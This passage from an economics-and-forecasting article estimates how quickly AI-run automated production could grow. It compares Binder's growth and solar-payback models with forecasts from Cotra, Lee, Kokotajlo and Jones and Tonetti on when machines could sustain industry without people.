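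The last two changes both replace machinery with labor. Binder estimates that robots and computers would cost about 8% of the wages they replace, so factories could use more of them and fewer specialized machines. The evidence for how far this could go comes from much smaller changes in wages, but methods that factories used in the past provide a check. A 1947 steel mill might employ ten times as many workers as a modern one but use less machinery per ton of steel, which makes it the better choice when labor is almost free. Binder let the model choose the best methods from five years between 1947 and 2017 for the 97 industries, out of 398, whose products are similar enough to compare.

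His central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. Construction delays would keep even large improvements from pushing it much lower.

These figures assume today's mix of fuels, which an economy growing this fast could not burn for long. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that, excluding things that only people need and ignoring construction delays, the economy could grow at a rate of 1.15 per year with today's energy sources but only 0.48 with current solar panels. Switching to solar raises the doubling time from 7 months to 17, which more than cancels the gain from removing the offices. Better solar technology would therefore help more than any of the changes in the table.

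### How quickly could solar power reproduce itself?

A solar panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce the energy that went into making it. If an economy gets all its energy from such panels, its growth rate g can't exceed

g ≤ 1 / T

where T is the payback time for the whole power system. Binder calculates that T is about 1.6 years for an economy that runs on today's solar panels, so g can't exceed 0.64 per year.

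A commenter on *The industrial explosion* argued that payback times would keep self-replicating factories from doubling as fast as Davidson and Hadshar expected. Another replied that duckweed, a small floating plant, also lives on sunlight and can double within days, so no law of physics requires a solar collector to take a year.

Binder's design shows how panels could get closer to that. Manufacturers build today's panels to survive about 25 years outdoors, and most of the material is there to make them durable. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel only has to last longer than it takes to replace itself. Binder's panel is a thin plastic film, designed to last a year, that robots unroll on the ground and staple down. Each square meter weighs about 100 grams and produces 40 watts, averaged over day and night. The shorter lifetime also speeds up testing, because engineers can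 test a panel for its full lifetime in a year.

Using less material is more promising than making each kilogram with less energy. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for turning ore into metal, and the best iron and aluminum plants use only about twice that minimum.

With batteries and a 1,000-kilometer transmission line, the system takes about 0.9 million joules to build for every watt it supplies. A watt is one joule per second, so the payback time is 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days. The limit on doubling time gets longer as Binder includes more of the work:

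| What the estimate includes | Shortest possible doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to make and install the system | 7 days |
| Time that materials spend in processing | 9 days |
| Energy and time to build the factories | 16 days |

Other versions of the design, with shorter lines or no batteries, have doubling times of 9 to 23 days. Allowing up to 12 days of transport and waiting between consecutive steps gives doubling times of about ten days to a month. If the factories needed as much equipment as industry does today, instead of the smaller amount in Binder's lighter plants, the 1,000-kilometer system would take about a month to double even before delays.

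These limits apply only to energy production, and the rest of the economy could grow much more slowly. If energy were free but everything else stayed the same, Binder's growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, a doubling time of five and a half months. Steel mills and machine tools would then limit growth.

Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up with faster growth, but is less sure about robots and chips, which need long supply chains. An advanced chip spends about 90 days in the factory. If the economy doubled every 16 days, it would grow about 50-fold in that time, so factories would have to start making chips for about 50 robots for every robot that existed at the time. Even if AI cut the 90 days to 30, the economy would nearly quadruple while each chip was in production.

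Growth this fast also couldn't last. By Binder's figures, covering all the world's land with these panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, compared with the 18 terawatts the world uses now. Going from 18 to 6,000 terawatts takes a little over eight doublings, or about four and a half months at 16 days each.

### What a fly copies and what a factory must copy

Davidson and Hadshar based their own estimate of the maximum speed on how fast animals reproduce. In warm conditions, a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a population with plenty of food can double in a day or two. A rat population takes about six weeks to double. They chose animals with brains because machines that rebuild an economy have to do complicated work. They concluded that days or weeks was a reasonable upper bound on how fast the number of robots could double.

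A commenter objected that evolution doesn't find the best possible design, and that nobody would treat a cheetah's speed as the limit for a machine. Davidson agreed that "upper bound" was wrong, but added that the estimate could also be too fast, because flies may not be able to rebuild an economy.

The second point is more serious. A fly eats sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made, and it only has to produce more flies. An automated economy has to start from ore, rock, air and sunlight. It also has to copy every kind of machine it depends on, including mines, smelters, chip factories and power lines, so its sustained growth is limited by whichever essential kind grows most slowly. Rats grow more slowly than flies but have the same advantages, so they aren't a much better comparison.

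Algae are closer in one respect, because they build themselves from sunlight, air, water and minerals, and the fastest double every couple of hours. But *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that algae can't generate electricity, form large stable structures or send energy over long distances. Power lines alone raise the payback time of Binder's solar system, without batteries, from 1.7 days if it uses the power on site to 12.3 days if it has to send the power 1,000 kilometers.

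One commenter proposed using fast-growing organisms as raw material for larger ones. One gram of engineered "fruit flies" that doubled every two days would grow into enough material for 10 billion robots of 100 kilograms each after 50 doublings, or 100 days. The flies would then merge into the robots through something like metamorphosis. Davidson replied that metamorphosis changes a single organism and doesn't combine millions of them, and that larger and more sophisticated animals consistently take longer to reproduce.

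Making the machines smaller is a less exotic way to use the same advantage. An engineer who commented on Binder's work estimated that most industrial processes run five times faster if everything is five times smaller, partly because parts have less distance to travel. Combined with running around the clock and using shorter-lived equipment, this cut the estimated doubling time of a machine shop from about a year to five weeks. Ovens and electric motors don't speed up when they shrink. Each product would also weigh only 1/125 as much, so the small machines would eventually have to build full-sized ones.

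Nanotechnology, meaning machines built on the scale of molecules, would take this much further. Binder expects the same costs of storing power and sending it across a country to keep doubling times at weeks. But if nanotechnology could do all its work where it collected its energy, Binder can't rule out energy production doubling in several days.

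## How long would it take to reach self-sustaining hardware production?

Machines would first have to become able to do every necessary job, and then people or machines would have to build enough of them. Forecasters disagree by decades about how long the first step will take. The second is easier to estimate because it depends mostly on how quickly today's industries can expand.

### How long the build-out takes

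Even if machines could do every job tomorrow, the economy could not start growing at its maximum rate. It makes plenty of consumer goods but too few machine tools and too little metal. Binder modeled how the United States could change this mix, using the 2017 input-output tables grouped into 71 industries.

A simpler calculation shows why growth starts slowly. Suppose investors put a fraction f of yearly output Y into a new automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If the sector can grow at rate g, its capital K changes at the rate

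dK/dt = gK + fY

Suppose also that it takes c dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year. Starting from nothing, the new sector produces as much as the old economy, so that total output has doubled, after

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gc/f)

About 13% of US output now goes into buildings, equipment and housing. With f = 0.13, g = 0.6 per year and c = 3, the first doubling takes 4.5 years, although the sector could double every 14 months. If investors put in only 0.1% of output, the first doubling takes 12.5 years. With less than a hundredth of the investment, it takes less than three times as long, because the sector soon funds most of its own growth.

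In the full model, which has no separate automated sector, a planner decides how much each industry produces and where to add capital. No industry can produce more than its buildings and machines allow. Consumption and foreign trade stay at their current levels. Binder measures progress by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because every other industry needs energy.

If factories run around the clock and new ones open instantly, energy output doubles in 2.4 years. It doubles again 1.4 years later and a third time 1.1 years after that. With today's working hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years.

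The first doubling is the slowest because the economy is still shifting effort between industries. An industry that makes up 1% of output can double if it receives another 1% of the economy's effort, so production of machinery and metals doubles within months. Doubling energy production takes far more effort because energy is already a large industry. Power plants also need a lot of capital per dollar of output, and the industries that supply this capital have to expand first. Most of that expansion is complete by the second doubling.

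Construction delays and consumption slow the process. The reinvested share in the table is a maximum, because the model never lets consumption fall below today's level. The delay is the time between paying for new capital and using it.

| Maximum share of output reinvested | Average delay | Energy output doubles after | Energy output quadruples after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 4.5 years |
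| 50% | 6 months | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 50% | 1 year | 5.8 years | 8.4 years |
| 30% | 6 months | 5.3 years | 8.5 years |
| 30% | 1 year | 6.7 years | More than 10 years |

The second row is a reasonable central case, with a first doubling after 4.3 years and the next 2.3 years later. Reinvesting more than about 70% doesn't help, because the industries that make capital goods can't use the extra money any faster. Converting existing buildings and machines saves at most a few months, because most of that capital is homes, shops and hospitals, which people still need and which would make poor factories.

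A real build-out could be slower than this. The planner knows in advance what every industry will need, while real investors would outbid each other for the same machinery and construction workers. Binder expects this competition to raise the prices of physical goods at first. The model also assumes that robot-run factories work well from the first day and that the economy keeps using today's fuels. Switching to solar or nuclear power would slow growth considerably. The model has only 71 industry groups, too few to show whether one product, such as advanced chips, holds everything else back. But companies will probably have automated a lot and built many more machines before AI can do the last jobs, which would shorten the build-out.

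### Cotra and Lee on when machines could manage alone

In *Self-sufficient AI* (January 5, 2026), Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. In a later conversation with Cotra, Lee gave this a less than 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10% to 20% chance that it would never happen.

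Cotra's and Lee's forecasts both include the time needed to mass-produce robots. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to between 100 million and a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. Binder's model reaches hundreds of millions of robots in about eight years, if factories run around the clock and open without delay. These two estimates are much closer than Cotra's and Lee's forecasts for the whole process, so Cotra and Lee mostly disagree about when suitable robots will exist.

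Cotra thinks poor control holds robots back more than their bodies do, as she believes it did with self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could quickly make existing humanoids useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and a human body can work for decades. A humanoid would not be worth buying if its elbow motor wore out every week.

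The effect of such wear depends on who does the repairs. Suppose a robot works for a week, then needs eight hours of repair and a $500 motor. If another robot does the repair, the labor takes time equal to about 5% of the first robot's working time. But the motors cost $26,000 a year, nearly as much as the $30,000 Binder assumes for a whole robot. In Binder's growth model, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing lengthened the doubling time to only 1.5 years. Frequent breakdowns would therefore make automation more expensive but not prevent it, provided that robots can do the repairs and make the motors.

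Lee's view also rests on how slowly earlier robots spread. Six years before the conversation, he saw Starship's small delivery robots carrying lunches along a university's sidewalks. They seemed to work well and needed no breakthrough, so he expected them to be everywhere soon. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that maintenance, engineering for reliability and thin profits slowed their spread. Waymo's cars handled 99% of situations correctly about ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long the remaining 1% would take.

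These cases are good evidence that a successful demonstration doesn't always lead quickly to mass use. They are weaker evidence about a future in which AI also does the engineering, because Starship and Waymo relied on human engineers to find and correct each fault, and Cotra expects AI to become much better at learning unfamiliar tasks. But AI would still need time to test whether a corrected part lasts.

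#### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee asked how long the rest of humanity would need to restart the world's chip factories if everyone in the industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks it could take decades, because much of what thousands of workers know is not in any textbook, such as which settings prevent a fault in one particular machine.

Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this knowledge while the experts are still working, because automating their jobs is profitable. She added that AI may become good enough at learning that it can work out what is missing by reading, experimenting and making mistakes.

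Her first reply is stronger for chipmaking, where engineers have to find and remove defects through slow trials on real wafers. AI that learned from the existing staff could skip much of this trial and error, while AI that started with textbooks would have to repeat it. But the training has to cover rare faults as well as routine work, because the machines would fail Cotra's test if they still needed people for some essential knowledge.

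#### Who would pay to automate the last jobs?

Cotra expects demand for AI chips to drive automation. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, is already struggling to supply AI companies. Lee agreed that more chip factories would be profitable, but doubted that robots would help much in creating them. Machines probably do most of the routine work already, and the industry may be short of experts instead.

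The incentive is weaker for the thousands of ordinary products that chip factories and power plants depend on. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over making these products without a separate project for each one, much as language models learned to write code, draft essays and hold conversations from the same broad training.

Lee expects companies to stop short of full automation, because a cheap specialized machine and a person are often better value than a humanoid robot. The machine does 95% to 99% of a job, and the person brings it parts or repairs it. If people do only 1% of the work, replacing them saves little, so production could remain 99% automated for years even after full automation becomes technically possible.

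Growth would eventually change this. If people still did 1% of the work, production could expand up to 100-fold before it used the whole workforce. Wages for the remaining jobs would rise sharply as production approached that limit. A government might also pay for full automation earlier, for example to keep weapons factories running in a war.

#### AI research as a shortcut

Cotra's relatively early date depends on AI speeding up its own development. A later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, distinguishes three stages in the automation of any industry. At adequacy, machines can keep the industry going without people, even if they do it badly. At parity, removing the AI would slow the industry more than removing the people. At supremacy, removing the people would make the industry more productive.

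For AI research, she expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would need far less data to learn physical skills, so automating mines and chip factories would mainly require installing AI and building enough robots. This assumes that physical skills are mostly a learning problem. If Lee is right about hands and durability, hardware development would still take years more after five years of rapid AI research.

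Cotra also considers a route without humanoids, in which superintelligent AI directs laboratory work and develops tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She and Lee disagree about how quickly AI could discover such technology. Lee thinks a smart enough AI would probably find a way but could take decades.

### Kokotajlo's faster scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects the build-out to take much less time. In an interview with Rodriguez in September 2025, he said a company with superintelligent AI might buy car factories or partner with their owners, because cars and robots use similar materials and parts. It would convert the factories to make humanoids, mining and construction robots, self-driving vehicles and machine tools, which would then help build more factories.

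People would do most of the work at first. The company would hire millions of them, many with no experience, and AI would watch through their phones and tell them where each part goes. In the introduction, Rodriguez summarizes the result as a robot economy "in months". Kokotajlo himself said AI would learn to operate robots very quickly, but that manufacturing enough of them would be more of a bottleneck.

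Denain and Rivière estimate that converting a car factory takes six to ten months, so the first new production lines could open within a year. The supply of precision gears would then limit the number of humanoids. They estimate that production would reach millions of humanoids a year three years after a surge in demand, though they don't account for superintelligent management. It is therefore plausible that a robot economy could start within months, but not that it could do without people that soon. Kokotajlo also suggested that a robot economy could eventually double every few weeks or even hours, as grass and algae do, but unlike them it would have to reproduce mines and chip factories to grow.

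His dates for the AI itself have moved several times:

- In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, in *AI 2027*, described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. They later explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the mental work people do. Their medians were somewhat later.
- By the September 2025 interview, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2029. He also saw a 10% to 20% chance of a long plateau in AI progress.
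- In January 2026, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reported a new forecast from his team, with autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034.
- In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, because coding agents had improved faster than expected. This is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using it for coding.
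- In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their forecasts slightly.

These revisions are mostly based on evidence about software. They change the estimate of when Kokotajlo's build-out might begin, but add no new evidence about how long it would take.

His team's latest scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The economy still roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

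Other recent forecasts mostly concern easier milestones. DonanımHaber's *The Economist yazdı* reports that Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, thinks robots could build copies of themselves within two years. If this means assembling robots from purchased parts, the forecast doesn't cover making the motors and chips or mining the raw materials. Minval Politika's *The Economist*, a summary of the magazine's coverage, reports that experts expect the first million humanoids in American homes in 5 to 15 years. That would be a large market, but household robots can be useful without being able to do the industrial work that self-sustaining production requires, such as maintaining power plants.

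### What if some tasks resist automation?

The economists Jones and Tonetti, in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), expect automation to raise output much more slowly. In their model, every product depends on many tasks, and doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing less of another. They call the tasks that hold output back "weak links". Total output is

Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

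where Yᵢ is the output of task i, αᵢ is its importance and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. (This version leaves out a factor for general productivity.) They assume that σ is below 1. If it is 0.5, the formula becomes

Y = 1 / Σ(αᵢ/Yᵢ)

Suppose there are 20 equally important tasks, and machines increase output tenfold on 19 of them while the last stays the same. Total output then rises 6.9-fold. Even with unlimited output on those 19 tasks, total output could rise only 20-fold. The limit would be lower if tasks were harder to substitute for one another (a lower σ).

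Binder's reply, that workers freed from the other 19 tasks can take on the last one, still holds in this model. Output can then grow 20-fold even if every product needs all 20 tasks in fixed proportions. In Binder's central case, that growth would take about 12 years if every doubling after the first took 2.3 years. Engineers would have that long to automate the last task.

The gain is much smaller if few workers can switch. If the remaining task employs 5% of workers and only 1% of the others can learn it, its share of workers rises to 5.95% and output can grow by only 19%. Lee points out that location matters too, since a person needed at a mine in Chile has to be in Chile. He thinks an AI-run society would need tens of millions of people for such jobs, while Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand could be enough.

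In Jones and Tonetti's own simulation, workers can also move between tasks, but automation raises output only 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060 above what steady growth at the old rate would produce. One reason is that automation proceeds gradually, at a pace based on US history, while Binder starts from when machines can do everything. Jones and Tonetti tried three versions of the future, including one in which people always keep a few tasks and one in which growth eventually becomes explosive. Output per person was similar in all three for the next 75 years, so over that period the speed of automation matters more than whether machines ever take over the last few tasks.

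Jones and Tonetti's simulation is mainly an argument that the first period will be long. They assume that AI will automate work at a pace consistent with that of past machines. They also call their numbers very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had already taken over.

Binder's reply can support the case for fast growth, but not for self-sustaining production. An economy that relies on people for one essential task could grow 20-fold and still stop if those people disappeared.

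### Regulation and slow adoption

Even capable robots can't run a power plant until its owners install them and regulators allow it. Cotra expects such obstacles to delay adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years. She argues in Planned Obsolescence that AI companies are eager to automate, face relatively little regulation and could take over slower suppliers. Her argument is more convincing for data centers than for mines and electricity grids, where many governments and local communities have a say.

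In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will determine how fast society changes. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Hardware production includes both kinds of task. A camera can check whether a gear is on its shaft, but no quick test can show whether a maintenance plan will keep a mine running for ten years.

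*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by two of them for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, and argues that adoption lags decades behind invention where safety is critical. Lags that long would delay self-sustaining production until long after Cotra's date. But Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such delays as fixed. They ask, for example, whether computer-based testing and different rules could shorten clinical trials for new drugs. They give no date for full automation.

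*A Cascade of Conscientiousness*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls laws and regulations the main impediment to building and using robots in the United States. The article announces a project to change those rules, so its author has a reason to emphasize them. The central case in Binder's model assumes that construction projects take about a year, and the first doubling takes 4.3 years. With two-year projects, which are closer to the norm in Western countries, it takes 5.8 years.

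Binder argues that regulators could delay an automated economy but would struggle to stop it. If one country banned the robots, another could allow them and become far richer within a few years. The simple formula supports part of this argument, since a small investment is enough to start the process. But the formula assumes investors can buy whatever they need. A permissive country would still need advanced chips, which depend on ASML's lithography machines. The few governments with influence over ASML and its suppliers could therefore slow automation well beyond their own borders.

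Binder points out that generative AI spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. He also considers a few years of slow adoption unimportant compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. However, generative AI reached people who already owned computers and phones. Robots have to be manufactured, installed and maintained, so Starship's delivery robots may be a better guide to the speed of adoption.

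### Comparing the estimates

The estimates start from different events and measure different things:

| Source | Starting point | Endpoint | Time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder, fastest case | Machines can do every job | US energy output doubles | 2.4 years | Round-the-clock work, no construction delays, consumption stays at today's level |
| Binder, central case | Machines can do every job | US energy output doubles | 4.3 years, then 2.3 for the next doubling | Round-the-clock work, six-month delays, up to half of output reinvested |
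| Cotra | January 2026 | AI can maintain and copy itself without people | Possibly 5 years, more likely than not within 10 | AI improves greatly, companies automate physical work at the same time |
| Lee, whole process | Their 2026 conversation | The same | Median 50 years, with a 10–20% chance of never | Robot bodies, repairs and unwritten knowledge take decades |
| Lee, build-out only | A prototype as capable as a human body | 100 million to a billion affordable robots | 10 to 20 years | Manufacturers also have to cut costs and make repairs easy |
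| Kokotajlo, interviewed by Rodriguez | Superintelligent AI | A robot economy, at first with human workers | Months | Converted car factories, workers coached by AI |
| Jones and Tonetti | The present | Output 19% above its old trend | By 2060 | Automation follows the pattern of US history |

Self-sustaining production could come before or after energy output doubles, which is Binder's endpoint. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are now needed to keep the world's AI systems running. Binder's model has about 20 million robots after four years, with round-the-clock work and no construction delays. If each replaces four workers, as in his cost estimate, they could do the work of 80 million people. There might therefore be enough robots before the whole economy had doubled, but production would still depend on people if the robots lacked even one essential skill.

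If the build-out takes about four years, machines would have to be capable of nearly every job by about 2032 to meet Cotra's forecast of self-sufficiency by early 2036, unless companies had already built much of the hardware by then. Subtracting Lee's 10 to 20 years from his median of 50 years gives a date of around 2056 to 2066 for a suitable robot prototype.
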